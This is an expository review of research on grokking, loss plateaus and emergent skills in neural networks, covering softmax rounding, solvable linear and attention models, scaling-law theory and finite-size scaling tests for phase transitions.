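In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue that generalization is delayed because scaling up the network's output scores comes to dominate the gradient. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Once the network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by multiplying all its scores by the same constant. With scores of 2 for the right answer and 0 for a single wrong one, the loss is 0.13. Doubling the scores reduces it to 0.02 without changing any answer.

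If the scores keep growing, rounding eventually stops the network from learning. The softmax adds up the exponentials of the scores, and with 32-bit numbers a very small term disappears when added to a much larger one. With a score of 9 for the right answer and −9 for each of two wrong answers, the computed probability of the right answer is exactly 1. The loss and the gradient for that answer then become zero, although their true values are not quite zero.

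Prieto and colleagues tested the two parts of this explanation separately. To test the role of scaling, they removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no weight decay and no delay. To test the role of rounding, they replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. A network that had stayed at chance on modular addition without weight decay now grokked, although its weights grew considerably.

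The second test doesn't isolate rounding, because the new function also changes the loss and how much larger scores reduce it. Switching to 64-bit numbers is a cleaner test. It let networks with more training data generalise further before they stopped, but the network with 40% of the data still failed, possibly because its scores eventually outgrew 64-bit precision as well.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) provide a better test in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. They rearranged the loss calculation so that small terms aren't lost to rounding, without changing the loss's mathematical definition. With weight decay, networks learning addition modulo 31 still grokked, and sooner with all five seeds. Their average test accuracy was 100%, compared with 94% for the standard calculation. On a harder task without weight decay, test accuracy rose to 61% and then fell to 23% with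 the standard calculation, but kept rising to 85% with the corrected one. Rounding errors can therefore slow or reverse generalisation, but they aren't the underlying cause of the delay.

### Which experiments separate the explanations

Many well-known facts about grokking fit all three explanations. The most useful experiments are those for which at least one theory makes a prediction that the others don't:

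| Change | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| More training data | The delay shrinks or vanishes | Fits all three |
| More weight decay, within limits | Grokking usually comes sooner | Fits all three |
| Smaller output scale | The delay vanishes | Late feature learning predicts this; numerical failure may also fit, since smaller scores postpone rounding errors |
| Retraining on a small subset | Test accuracy collapses below a threshold | Only competing circuits predicted the threshold |
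| Squared error and no weight decay | Grokking, with growing weights | Neither weight decay nor the softmax is necessary |
| Corrected softmax, with weight decay | Grokking comes sooner | Rounding isn't necessary |
| Corrected softmax, without weight decay | Test accuracy keeps rising instead of collapsing | Rounding can stop a network from generalising |

The result for weight decay is ambiguous because weight decay has a role in every theory. Varma and colleagues hold that it favors the efficient circuit, while Prieto and colleagues hold that it keeps the scores from growing too large. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a network that first fits the data quickly in a lazy regime, then slowly moves towards better features. Weight decay can trigger or accelerate this second stage.

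The explanations are also partly compatible, because they address different parts of the process. Varma and colleagues explain why the general circuit eventually takes over but not why it develops slowly. A lazy start could be the reason. Rounding errors would then explain why some networks without weight decay never develop the circuit. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, removing weight decay prevented grokking, and excluded loss never rose, so the waves apparently didn't form. Weight decay might be needed there to favour the waves or just to keep the gradients from vanishing. Repeating that run with the corrected softmax would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

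Progress measures could make other experiments more informative too. When a smaller output scale removes the delay, we don't know which phase changed. If a lazy start causes the delay, restricted loss should begin to fall within the first 1,400 epochs, while the network is still memorising. If it begins to fall at the usual time and only cleanup is shorter, the theory needs revising.

None of the three explanations covers every case. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which has no circuits to compete and no features to learn. In a newer theory, Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, argue that generalising on modular arithmetic requires the kind of noise that adaptive optimisers such as AdamW produce. Their evidence is that plain gradient descent did not generalise when they added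 equal noise in every direction. Noise of that kind can't be a general requirement, since the transformer that learned subtraction in 400 steps used a modified form of plain gradient descent.

### Whether progress measures give warning

Excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped, but Nanda and colleagues only found this afterwards, when they used what they knew about the finished network to analyze its earlier checkpoints. The key frequencies differ between seeds, so nobody can compute these exact measures until a run is over, which is too late for a warning. Researchers could instead remove each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and use the largest resulting loss. This doesn't require the finished network, but someone still has to know that the solution will consist of waves.

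The timing of the jump may be hard to predict, even with the right measure. All five one-layer networks finished memorising by about 1,400 epochs, but they generalised at different times. Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict when a network will generalise.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tried to build an alarm that requires no knowledge of the mechanism. It works as follows:

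1. At each training step, record the log probability that the network gives to the right answer on 100 fixed training examples.
2. Summarise these values by 19 percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.
3. Divide training into short windows, and in each one fit a linear rule for how the percentiles change from step to step.
4. Measure how badly the rule reproduces the percentiles. Raise an alarm if the error is more than ten times the run's baseline in two windows in a row.

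The idea is that the output changes in a simple, regular way during memorisation and less regularly as the network reorganises. Wang and colleagues tested the alarm on 17 new runs of a two-layer transformer learning modular addition, five of which grokked. They also reported stricter and looser rules:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times the baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
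| Above 10 times in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Above 20 times once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

Under the main rule, only four of the ten alarms (40%) were correct. That is slightly better than raising an alarm on every run, which would be correct for 5 of 17 (29%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 28% to 99% for the share of grokking runs caught and from 142 to 2,426 steps for the median lead time.

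The error separates grokking runs from non-grokking runs better than the alarm does. A score based on the error ranks a randomly chosen grokking run above a randomly chosen non-grokking run about 93% of the time. Setting the threshold is the problem. On another set of seeds, the main rule raised almost no alarms and detected none of the grokking runs.

The lead times may also overstate how early the warning comes, because Wang and colleagues measured them to the step at which test accuracy passed 99%, when most of the jump is over. Some alarms may have come when test accuracy was already visibly rising. A fairer test would measure lead time to the start of the rise and compare the alarm with a simple rule, such as an alert when test accuracy passes 5%.

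Wang and colleagues compared their measure with the size of the weights. In a group of 22 runs, ranking by weight size placed grokking runs above others 98% of the time, while ranking by the largest error reached in each run did so 41% of the time. This difference may partly reflect weight decay, which varied between runs, directly affects weight size, and is known to the experimenter from the start. When the researchers set alarm thresholds that aimed for a false-alarm rate of 50%, their measure detected 75% of grokking runs, with a median lead time of about 270 steps, while weight size detected none.

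They also halved the learning rate whenever the alarm went off. Over ten runs, this did not reliably lead to earlier generalisation than halving it at fixed or random times. A tenth of the runs with the alarm failed, while none failed with the other two schedules.

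## Solving a simplified model of learning

Nanda and colleagues could measure the wave algorithm as it formed, but they could not predict when a network would generalise. In a solvable model, a formula gives the time of the jump, based on the starting weights, the data and the learning rate. To get such a formula, researchers simplify the network and the task until they can solve the equations, and some of these simplifications can create or remove the jump.

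### What each simplification does

| Simplification | Why it helps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear units, which only add up weighted inputs | The whole network reduces to a product of weights | Any rule that isn't a weighted sum of the inputs |
| Uncorrelated inputs of equal variance | Learning one feature doesn't disturb another through the data | The correlations in natural data |
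| Unlimited data | Averages over examples become fixed numbers | Memorisation and overfitting |
| Very small training steps | A sequence of updates becomes a differential equation | Noise and instability from large steps |
| Tiny starting weights, lined up with the features | Each feature follows its own equation | Competition between features for the same units |
| Infinite width | Sums over random units settle at their averages | Differences between seeds |

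Taking a network's width to infinity needs care because the choice of scaling can remove the plateau in the error. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that with one common scaling, each weight in a layer of *p* units has to move by only about 1/√*p* to fit the data. At 10,000 units, that is about 1% of its starting size. The features then hardly change, which is the "lazy" training described in the work on grokking, and the error starts falling at once, so a theorem about such a network can't explain a plateau. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly points out that a theorem for the lazy case may explain why a wide network converges without explaining how it learns features.

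### A linear network with two layers

The standard example comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. Suppose an input *x* has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct output is *sx*. The first layer multiplies *x* by *a* and the second multiplies the result by *b*, so the network's output is *abx*. Its average squared error, halved, is ½(*s* − *ab*)². Gradient descent with small steps gives

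τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, τ is 1,000 steps. As in the product of three numbers that illustrated clamping, small weights hold each other back.

Let *u* = *ab*, which is how much of the feature the network has learned. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and a² + b² is 2*u*. So

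τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at *u*₀ and levels off at *s*:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

Rearranging it gives the time needed to reach any value *u*:

t = (τ/2s) × ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

With *s* = 1 and *u*₀ = 0.001, the network has learned half of the feature after about 3.5τ. With *s* = 0.5, it takes about 6.2τ. The rise from 10% to 90% takes (τ/2s) × ln 81, or about 2.2τ/*s*. This time doesn't depend on *u*₀, because the speed of learning depends only on the current value of *u*, not on how long *u* stayed near zero.

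| Starting value u₀, with s = 1 | Half learned at | Time from 10% to 90% | Rise as a share of the time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3τ | 2.2τ | 65% |
| 0.001 | 3.5τ | 2.2τ | 48% |
| One in a million | 6.9τ | 2.2τ | 27% |
| One in a trillion | 13.8τ | 2.2τ | 15% |

Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the plateau without making the rise steeper. The curve in the last row looks like a sudden jump only because a plot of the whole run squeezes the rise into a small part of the horizontal axis. The network learns throughout the run, at a speed proportional to how much it has already learned, and the equation contains no threshold at which learning starts.

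A one-layer network has no such plateau. Its single weight θ follows τ dθ/dt = *s* − θ, so it moves fastest at the start and gets halfway to *s* after 0.7τ, whatever the value of *s*. The plateau also occurs only if both layers start small. If *a* starts at 1 and *b* at 0, the two-layer network learns half of the feature in about 0.6τ.

Adding layers makes the plateau's length much more sensitive to the starting weights. Saxe and colleagues show that with three layers of equal weights, the equation becomes τ du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u). If *s* = 1 and every weight starts at 0.1, *u* reaches half of *s* after 2.3τ with two layers and 9.1τ with three. Starting every weight at 0.01 instead increases these times to 4.6τ and 99τ.

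### Learning one feature after another

A full linear network has weight matrices instead of single weights. With uncorrelated inputs, the singular value decomposition splits the matrix relating inputs to outputs into pairs, each linking one input direction to one output direction with its own strength *s*. If the starting weights line up with these directions, each pair follows the equation above independently, and the network learns the strongest pair first.

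Suppose there are two features, with strengths 1 and 0.5. The halved squared error starts at 0.625 and falls to 0.125 once the network has learned the first. With *u*₀ = 0.001, the second feature reaches 10% of its full strength at 4.0τ, before the first reaches 90% at 4.6τ, so the two drops in error overlap. With *u*₀ = 10⁻⁶, the first reaches 90% at 8.0τ and the second reaches 10% only at 10.9τ, which leaves a visible plateau between the drops. Whether a loss curve has separate steps can thus depend on the starting weights, even when the task is the same.

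On each plateau, the network is close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss isn't at a minimum. If both weights were exactly zero, neither would change, because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight. But any small positive *u* grows exponentially until the network leaves the saddle. The network then approaches the next saddle, where it has learned the first feature but not the second. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning. These linear networks have no suboptimal local minima to get stuck in.

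Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with two simulations on data generated from a branching tree of categories. One used a linear network with small random starting weights, in which features do compete. The other used tanh units, which are nearly linear for small inputs and level off for large ones. Both roughly followed the predicted curves. Saxe and colleagues warn that the match with tanh units probably depends on the problem, and that the formula should become inaccurate once the units leave their linear range.

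### From many small jumps to a smooth loss curve

Many sudden steps can add up to a smooth loss curve, as in the earlier example of 100 skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain why the curve should also follow a power law. They make three assumptions:

- What a model has to learn consists of separate skills or facts, each of which it has either learned or not.
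- Models learn the most useful skills first.
- The frequency with which text calls for the *k*th skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), for some positive constant α.

Suppose every prediction relies on one skill, and learning a skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever the text calls for it. The loss that remains after *n* skills is then proportional to the total frequency of all the unlearned ones, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. With α = 0.5, the sums work out as follows:

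| Skills learned | Avoidable loss remaining | Part of the remainder that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.005% |

Every tenfold increase in the number of skills cuts the remaining loss to about a third. Each skill is still learned in one step, but after the first hundred or so, no single step would be visible in the average.

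To turn this into a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues add an assumption about what limits *n*. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^(−α). If a model needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, rare skills require far more data, and the avoidable loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), where D is the number of examples. With α = 0.5, ten times the parameters would multiply the avoidable loss by 0.32, while ten times the data would multiply it by 0.46.

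They tested this on a synthetic task, *multitask sparse parity*. Each input consists of control bits followed by task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it indicates which subtask applies. Each subtask has its own three task bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. For example, if a subtask uses bits 1, 4 and 6, the answer for 011001 is "odd", because only bit 6 of those three is a one. There were 500 subtasks and 100 task bits, and the subtask frequencies followed the assumed law with α = 0.4.

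The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, usually earlier for more frequent subtasks. The average loss fell smoothly, close to the predicted power laws. Many such drops can therefore produce a smooth scaling law. But the experimenters built the separate subtasks and their frequencies into the data, so the result isn't evidence that language consists of separate skills like these.

The evidence from language models is much weaker. In the Pythia family, the loss fell with size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, excluding the largest model, which didn't fit. On most individual tokens, the loss improved at several sizes instead of dropping at one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens takes several skills, but they accept that a single gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops may be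 noise. PolyPythias later added nine runs per size for models of up to 410 million parameters, which would allow a better test at those sizes.

They also tried to measure the frequencies directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change its weights in similar ways, treating each group as a skill. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with the 1.083 implied by the loss curve. If the exponent is between 1.04 and 1.44, ten times the parameters could multiply the avoidable loss by anything from 0.91 to 0.36. This range is consistent with the theory, but also with almost any plausible scaling law.

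### Giving each skill its own learning curve

The quantization model assumes that skills arrive in steps and doesn't derive this from training. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, supply the missing derivation for multitask sparse parity by combining it with the linear network. Their model's output is

a₁b₁g₁(x) + a₂b₂g₂(x) + … + a_N b_N g_N(x)

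where g_k is the correct parity, +1 or −1, on inputs that belong to subtask *k*, and 0 on all others. The model only has to learn how much of each g_k to use. Since no input belongs to two subtasks, each product a_k b_k follows its own S-shaped curve, at a speed proportional to the subtask's frequency. The time at which skill *k* emerges is therefore proportional to k^(α+1).

Michaud and colleagues had to assume this relation between frequency and training time, but in this model it follows from gradient descent. The relation gives the same exponent for training steps as for data, −α/(α+1). Nam and colleagues also derive how best to use a fixed amount of compute, defined as parameters times training steps. The best split uses just enough steps to learn as many skills as the parameters can hold, and the loss then falls as compute to the power −α/(α+2).

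A real network has to discover the functions g_k, but the model has them built in because no linear network can compute parity. To account for this difference, Nam and colleagues slow the learning of every skill by the same constant factor. They found that a factor of 22 fit an ordinary two-layer network trained on a single skill, and then kept it fixed. With α = 0.6, the second skill should take about 3 times as long to emerge as the first, and the fifth about 13 times as long. The curves for a network trained on five skills matched these predictions well. In a transformer trained with α = 0.9, the emergence times also followed k^(α+1).

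The predictions for data and network size each needed a constant of their own, 800 examples and 4 hidden units per skill. All three predictions broke down somewhere:

- Over time, the real network took longer to finish learning a skill, because it spreads the skill over several hidden units that learn at different speeds.
- With few examples of a skill, the network learned less than predicted and then improved more abruptly. Nam and colleagues suspect that it treats a few rare examples as noise.
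- With few hidden units, results varied a lot between runs, because some networks learned a rare skill in place of a more common one.

The success of a single slowing factor means that each skill took about the same number of relevant examples to discover. This may be because all the skills were equally hard. Mixing subtasks that depend on two, three and four bits would test whether frequency still predicts the order in which they are learned.

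### Induction heads in a minimal transformer

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, applied the same approach to attention. The network reads *N* pairs, each an item followed by its label, and then one of the items again, and it must output that item's label. They first trained a fairly standard two-layer transformer without multilayer perceptrons and found that its weights had a simple, regular structure. To explain this structure mathematically, they had to change a good deal:

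| | Changes for the proof about structure | Further changes for the proof about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Items, labels and positions are random vectors with no preferred direction. A label's position vector is its item's with the two halves swapped. The loss is the squared error on the final answer. | All vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The question is always about the last pair. |
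| Architecture | There are two layers with one head each. A single matrix replaces the query and key matrices, and heads copy their inputs unchanged. Each layer's output is appended to its input instead of added to it. | No position can attend to itself. |
| Training | All weights start at exactly zero. Each step uses the average gradient over all possible data. | Only three numbers can change, and time is continuous. |

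The proof about structure uses symmetry. Rotating all the items in the same way leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the average gradient can't favour any direction. This forces each block of the weight matrices to be zero or a simple fixed pattern multiplied by a number. There are 19 such numbers whatever the network's size, so with vectors of length 32, training moves the network's 28,672 weights through only 19 dimensions.

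In simulations, three of the 19 numbers grew much larger than the rest. They control how strongly each label attends to its item, how strongly the final item attends to the matching label, and how strongly the network outputs that label. Together they form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three and held the rest at zero, the loss dropped in almost the same way, but slightly earlier.

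For this model, they proved that the parts form from back to front, and that the time until all three numbers pass ½ grows in proportion to *N*². The output strength grows first because even an average over the whole context contains a little of the right label. The matching step is slow because its signal passes through two untrained attention layers, each diluting it by a factor of about *N*. Once matching works a little, the first layer gets a strong signal and forms too. In the task that Zucchet and colleagues solved, which has only one attention step to learn, the plateau grew in proportion to the sequence length rather than its square.

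The three numbers reach the threshold of ½ at the end of the slow phase, before the loss drops. With 32 pairs, a network whose numbers have just passed ½ still gives the right label only about 1.6% of its attention, hardly more than an even spread. In the published equations, for long contexts, the numbers pass ½ at about 1.7*N*² and the loss drops at about 2.5*N*², in units where the learning rate is 1. Both times are quadratic in *N*, but the drop in a measured loss curve should come later than the time given by the theorem.

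The 19-dimension result is a theorem about the simplified transformer, but the finding that only three of those dimensions matter comes from simulations of it. The quadratic-time result is a theorem about a model that has only those three numbers. The simulations that confirm it use the same assumptions, so they check the algebra more than its relevance to ordinary transformers. These results don't show that a language model takes four times as long to form induction heads when its context is twice as long. Muşat and colleagues also suggest that the context that matters may be shorter in natural text, which tends to repeat a word soon after its first use.

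### How to test a solvable model

An S-shaped curve is weak evidence for any of these theories, because many processes produce one. A stronger test has four steps:

1. Derive how the timing should change with something the experimenter controls, and write down the exponent before training.
2. Fit any free constants on one setting, then keep them fixed for all the others.
3. Relax the assumptions one at a time.
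4. Continue until the prediction fails, and report where it did.

The analysis of the linear network, for example, implies that dividing all the starting weights of a two-layer network by 10 should lengthen the plateau by about 2.3τ/*s*, and that dividing them by 10 again should add the same amount. With three layers, each division should multiply the plateau's length by roughly 10. For the induction-head result, a researcher could train ordinary two-layer transformers on 16, 32, 64 and 128 pairs, with small random starting weights and several seeds, and fit the exponent. A value near 2 would suggest that the theorem holds without its unrealistic assumptions. If the exponent is instead near 1, that would suggest that one of the two dilutions disappears in an ordinary network, and restoring the assumptions one by one would show which of them matters.

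Assumptions about the optimiser are often the first to fail. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. For optimisers that adapt their step sizes, it proposes that the time to learn the *n*th skill is proportional to *n*, not n^(α+1). With α = 0.5, the loss would then fall with training steps to the power −0.5 instead of −0.33.

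*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a simple model and relaxes its assumptions in order. The first model is a one-layer linear network whose random weight matrix has to learn a target with a single direction. Each training step shrinks the random part by a factor of 1 − ε, where ε is the step size, and adds a little of the target. Eventually the target direction stands out from the random part as a separate eigenvalue (a number that measures how strongly a matrix acts along one direction). For a large square matrix with a starting variance scale of 1, this happens when the random part has shrunk to half its initial size, after about 69 steps at ε = 0.01. The paper then adds nonlinear units and further layers, then random batches and limited data, and finally real datasets. In nonlinear and multilayer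 networks, the boundaries between successful and unsuccessful training keep their general shape, which is a weaker result than keeping their predicted positions.

In the same example, the eigenvalue separates at a definite moment, but the error shrinks by the same factor at every step. A sharp change inside a network therefore doesn't imply a jump in its performance.

Most of these models explain jumps during training. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, solve a model of jumps that occur as network size increases. A linear network with *N* hidden units is trained on a mixture of tasks, each made up of several features that no other task uses. They prove that the best such network keeps the *N* features with the highest utility, defined as the task's frequency times the feature's strength. Suppose task A makes up 85% of the data and has features of strength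 1, 0.25 and 0.11, while task B makes up 15% and has one feature of strength 1. The utilities are 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09 for A, and 0.15 for B. A network with two hidden units uses both for A and never learns B, even with unlimited data, although it could easily learn B alone. A network with three units uses the third to learn B.

The theorem gives an exact width for this linear network, but the corresponding claim about language models is only that small ones neglect rare and complex tasks because common tasks use up their capacity. Huang and colleagues tested that claim by adding new tasks at controlled frequencies to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. This supports the predicted order, but we can't use the formula to calculate how many parameters a language model needs, because nobody has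 listed the features in natural text or measured their strengths.

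## Testing whether a jump is a true phase transition

Since a steep curve at a single network size can't distinguish a phase transition from a crossover, an experimenter has to compare sizes. Physicists who simulate magnets do this with a method called finite-size scaling. The steps go in order:

1. Choose an order parameter and a size variable, which should enlarge the system without changing its kind.
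2. Plot the order parameter against the control parameter at each size. The curves should get steeper as the size grows.
3. Look for a point where the curves of a suitable ratio cross at every size. If the crossing keeps drifting, there may be no fixed transition point.
4. Measure the fluctuations near that point. At a transition their peak keeps growing with size, and at a crossover it levels off.
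5. Only then ask whether the transition is first-order or second-order.

Step 3 usually relies on the Binder ratio:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

Here m is the order parameter, which in a magnet measures how well the atoms line up, and the brackets are averages over repeated measurements. Well above the critical temperature, m follows a bell curve around zero, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3⟨m²⟩² and U is 0. Well below it, m is almost always close to +M or −M, and U is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. U gets closer to these limits in larger magnets, but at the critical temperature it is about the same at every size, so the curves of U against temperature for different sizes cross there.

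### Modular addition with 13 primes

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied these steps to addition modulo a prime p, a task on which small transformers grok. It used p as the size variable and the fraction of the p² possible sums used for training as the control parameter. All the networks were two-layer transformers of width 128. The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,500 runs. A finer sweep covered six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46, again with 50 seeds for each combination.

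Their order parameter describes the network's internal representations of sums it has not trained on:

m = ln(variance along the five strongest directions / variance along all other directions)

The measure m is 2.2 if five directions carry 90% of the variance and 4.6 if they carry 99%. A network that has organised its representations around a few waves should have a high m. Bi and colleagues averaged m over the last 40 measurements of each run, so they tested for a transition as the amount of data varies, rather than one during training, when test accuracy suddenly rises.

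The curves of m became steeper as p grew. The later steps gave these results:

| | First sweep | Finer sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Training fraction where the curves of U cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of unlimited growth | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest value of U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |
| Order of the transition | Leans towards second-order | Unresolved |

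Bi and colleagues compared two formulas for how the peak of the fluctuations changes with the prime p. One was a power law, A·p^k, which grows without limit. The other was A(1 − e^(−bp)), which levels off, as a crossover should. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores how well a formula fits, with a penalty for each adjustable number. Both formulas have two adjustable numbers, so the AIC difference depends only on their errors. With one peak per prime, a difference of 11.4 means that the saturating formula's squared error was 2.4 times the power law's, and a difference of 16.8 means that it was 16 times the power law's. The power law also had the better AIC for subtraction and multiplication, by 9.2 and 8.7.

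The evidence conflicts on whether the transition is first-order. U became negative at the two largest primes, which hints that it is. For example, U would be −0.67 if m were large in a fifth of the runs and zero in the rest. But a first-order transition should split the seeds into two groups, and Bi and colleagues found only one. Their check required similar numbers of runs on each side of a gap, so it could have missed a small second group. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) argued in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* for a first-order transition in an idealised limit, and the new data neither confirm this nor rule it out.

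### Does a larger modulus make a larger system?

Bi and colleagues chose to vary p because increasing it enlarges the task without changing the network. But it also increases the number of training examples and reduces how many times the network can go through them. At a training fraction of 0.39, the network gets about 1,100 examples when p is 53 and about 61,500 when p is 397. Each run is limited to 40,000 steps of 512 examples, which allows about 18,700 passes through the smaller training set but only 333 through the larger one. The boundary could therefore depend partly on the training budget.

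Another concern is that the network's width stays fixed at 128 while the number of possible answers it has to distinguish rises from 53 to 397. Bi and colleagues accept that capacity could become the bottleneck for much larger primes. Repeating the sweep at widths of 64 and 256, and training longer on the largest primes, would show whether the crossing stays near 0.4.

Other work suggests that the critical fraction may not stay constant as p grows. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) found that the fraction of data needed to generalise falls as p increases. When Nanda and colleagues raised p from 113 to 401 and kept their other settings, the network generalised immediately from 30% of the sums. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi and colleagues, 2024) proved that networks in the lazy regime need a constant fraction of all the sums, while networks that learn features can generalise from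 far fewer. A critical fraction that looks constant between p = 53 and p = 397 might therefore still shrink towards zero for much larger primes, in which case the fraction would be the wrong control parameter.

### Weak points in the crossing and the fluctuations

The saturating formula is a weak alternative to test against because it can grow at most in proportion to p. Between p = 149 and p = 397, it can rise by a factor of no more than 2.7. A crossover whose peak grew faster at first and levelled off later would look like a power law over this range. Bi and colleagues say they tested only a simple alternative, and an S-shaped one would be a fairer test.

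Bi and colleagues also measure fluctuations differently from physicists. In a magnet at the critical point, the variance of m shrinks as the number of atoms increases, but the variance multiplied by the number of atoms grows without limit. Bi and colleagues multiplied the variance by the number of seeds, which was always 50, so their peak can grow only if the variance grows. The standard theory doesn't predict that growth, which may happen because their m is a logarithm and has no upper limit.

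The logarithm is also a problem for the Binder ratio U, which depends on where zero lies. If half the runs have m = −1 and half have m = 1, U is 0.67. Adding 1 to every value of m lowers U to 0.33, although the differences between runs stay the same. Zero has a physical meaning in a magnet, but here it is the point where five directions carry half of the variance, and the choice of five is a convention. The results were similar with three directions but weaker with ten.

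The location of the crossing is also less certain than the narrow spread suggests. The two sweeps disagree by 0.028. Bi and colleagues kept only the crossings on what they call the dominant branch, and the finer sweep could not have found any outside 0.36 to 0.46. All 50 seeds at each setting also shared one train-test split, so an unlucky split would affect all of them. Fits of the exponents that normally describe a transition gave inconsistent values. The study provides good evidence that the boundary sharpens over the tested range, but much weaker evidence that it would become singular.

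### Other sizes and other fluctuations

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, used the number of parameters, from 81 to 2,001, as the size variable. Wang let unusually large gradients spill over to other weights and measured how the largest resulting cascade grew with network size. The exponent of that growth rose from 0.90 before the jump to 1.20 after it. But the task was XOR, which has only four possible inputs, and the networks trained on all of them, so there could be no delay between memorising and generalising to unseen inputs.

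Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, treated training time as the counterpart of temperature and the variance between 30 seeds as the counterpart of thermal fluctuations. They warn that variation between seeds is not equivalent to thermal fluctuation, and the comparison can mislead when runs jump at different times. Suppose a quantity changes by 100 units per epoch during the jump, and the timing of the jump varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 epochs. At a fixed epoch during the jump, the quantity will then have a standard deviation of about 300 units between runs. The variance will peak where the curve is steepest, even without any critical behavior. Aligning the runs at their jumps before computing the variance removes this effect.

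In a solvable model, the size variable and the order parameter come from the theory. For the linear network of Park and colleagues, the size variable is the dimensions of the weight matrix, and the order parameter is the matrix's alignment with the target. In the example given earlier, the target direction separates from the random part after a single update if the step size exceeds one half. Binder curves for matrices of different sizes cross at one critical step size.

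### Copying by attention

Lavie and colleagues also began with theory. They wrote the attention pattern of their copying head as a mixture:

attention = c₁ × (equal attention to every token) + c₂ × (attention to the previous token only)

The two coefficients are the order parameters, up to fixed scale factors. The theory assigns a probability to every pattern, based on how well it fits the training examples and how likely random weights are to produce it. The most probable pattern lies at the lowest point of a landscape over c₁ and c₂, which changes as the number of examples grows.

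With linear attention, the lowest point of the landscape starts at zero, where the head contributes nothing. Reversing the signs of both coefficients leaves the landscape unchanged, because the output weights can reverse too. Past a threshold, the lowest point moves away from zero in one of two opposite directions. This is a second-order transition because the movement is continuous and breaks the symmetry. The head now attends to every token equally. As the number of examples increases further, the head shifts towards copying, but this change is only a crossover because no symmetry is left to break.

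With standard attention, the weights must sum to one, so the head can't switch itself off. This leaves one free number, the share of attention that moves from the even spread to the previous token. The landscape has two valleys, one near the even spread and one near copying. At around 300 training examples, the copying valley becomes the deeper one and the most probable pattern jumps to it, which is why the transition is first-order.

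Lavie and colleagues checked the theory by sampling networks with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics and by training networks with Adam. Langevin dynamics adds noise to gradient descent so that, over a long run, it visits weight settings in proportion to their probability. Results from both methods followed the predicted curves closely. Every Adam run with standard attention reached the most probable pattern, but some runs with linear attention got stuck, and Lavie and colleagues left those out of the published results. The location of the linear transition is less clear, because the formula gives about 23 examples while the description of the experiments gives around 100.

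With standard attention, the number of examples needed should also grow with sequence length L, roughly as L(ln L)², so going from 25 to 50 tokens should nearly triple it. Lavie and colleagues varied the length and the vocabulary and found that the measured boundary followed their full formula.

As noted earlier, fluctuations in the order parameter grow before the second-order transition but not before the first-order one. This finding comes from comparing networks trained on different amounts of data, so we need separate evidence to know whether fluctuations give the same warning over time within a single training run.

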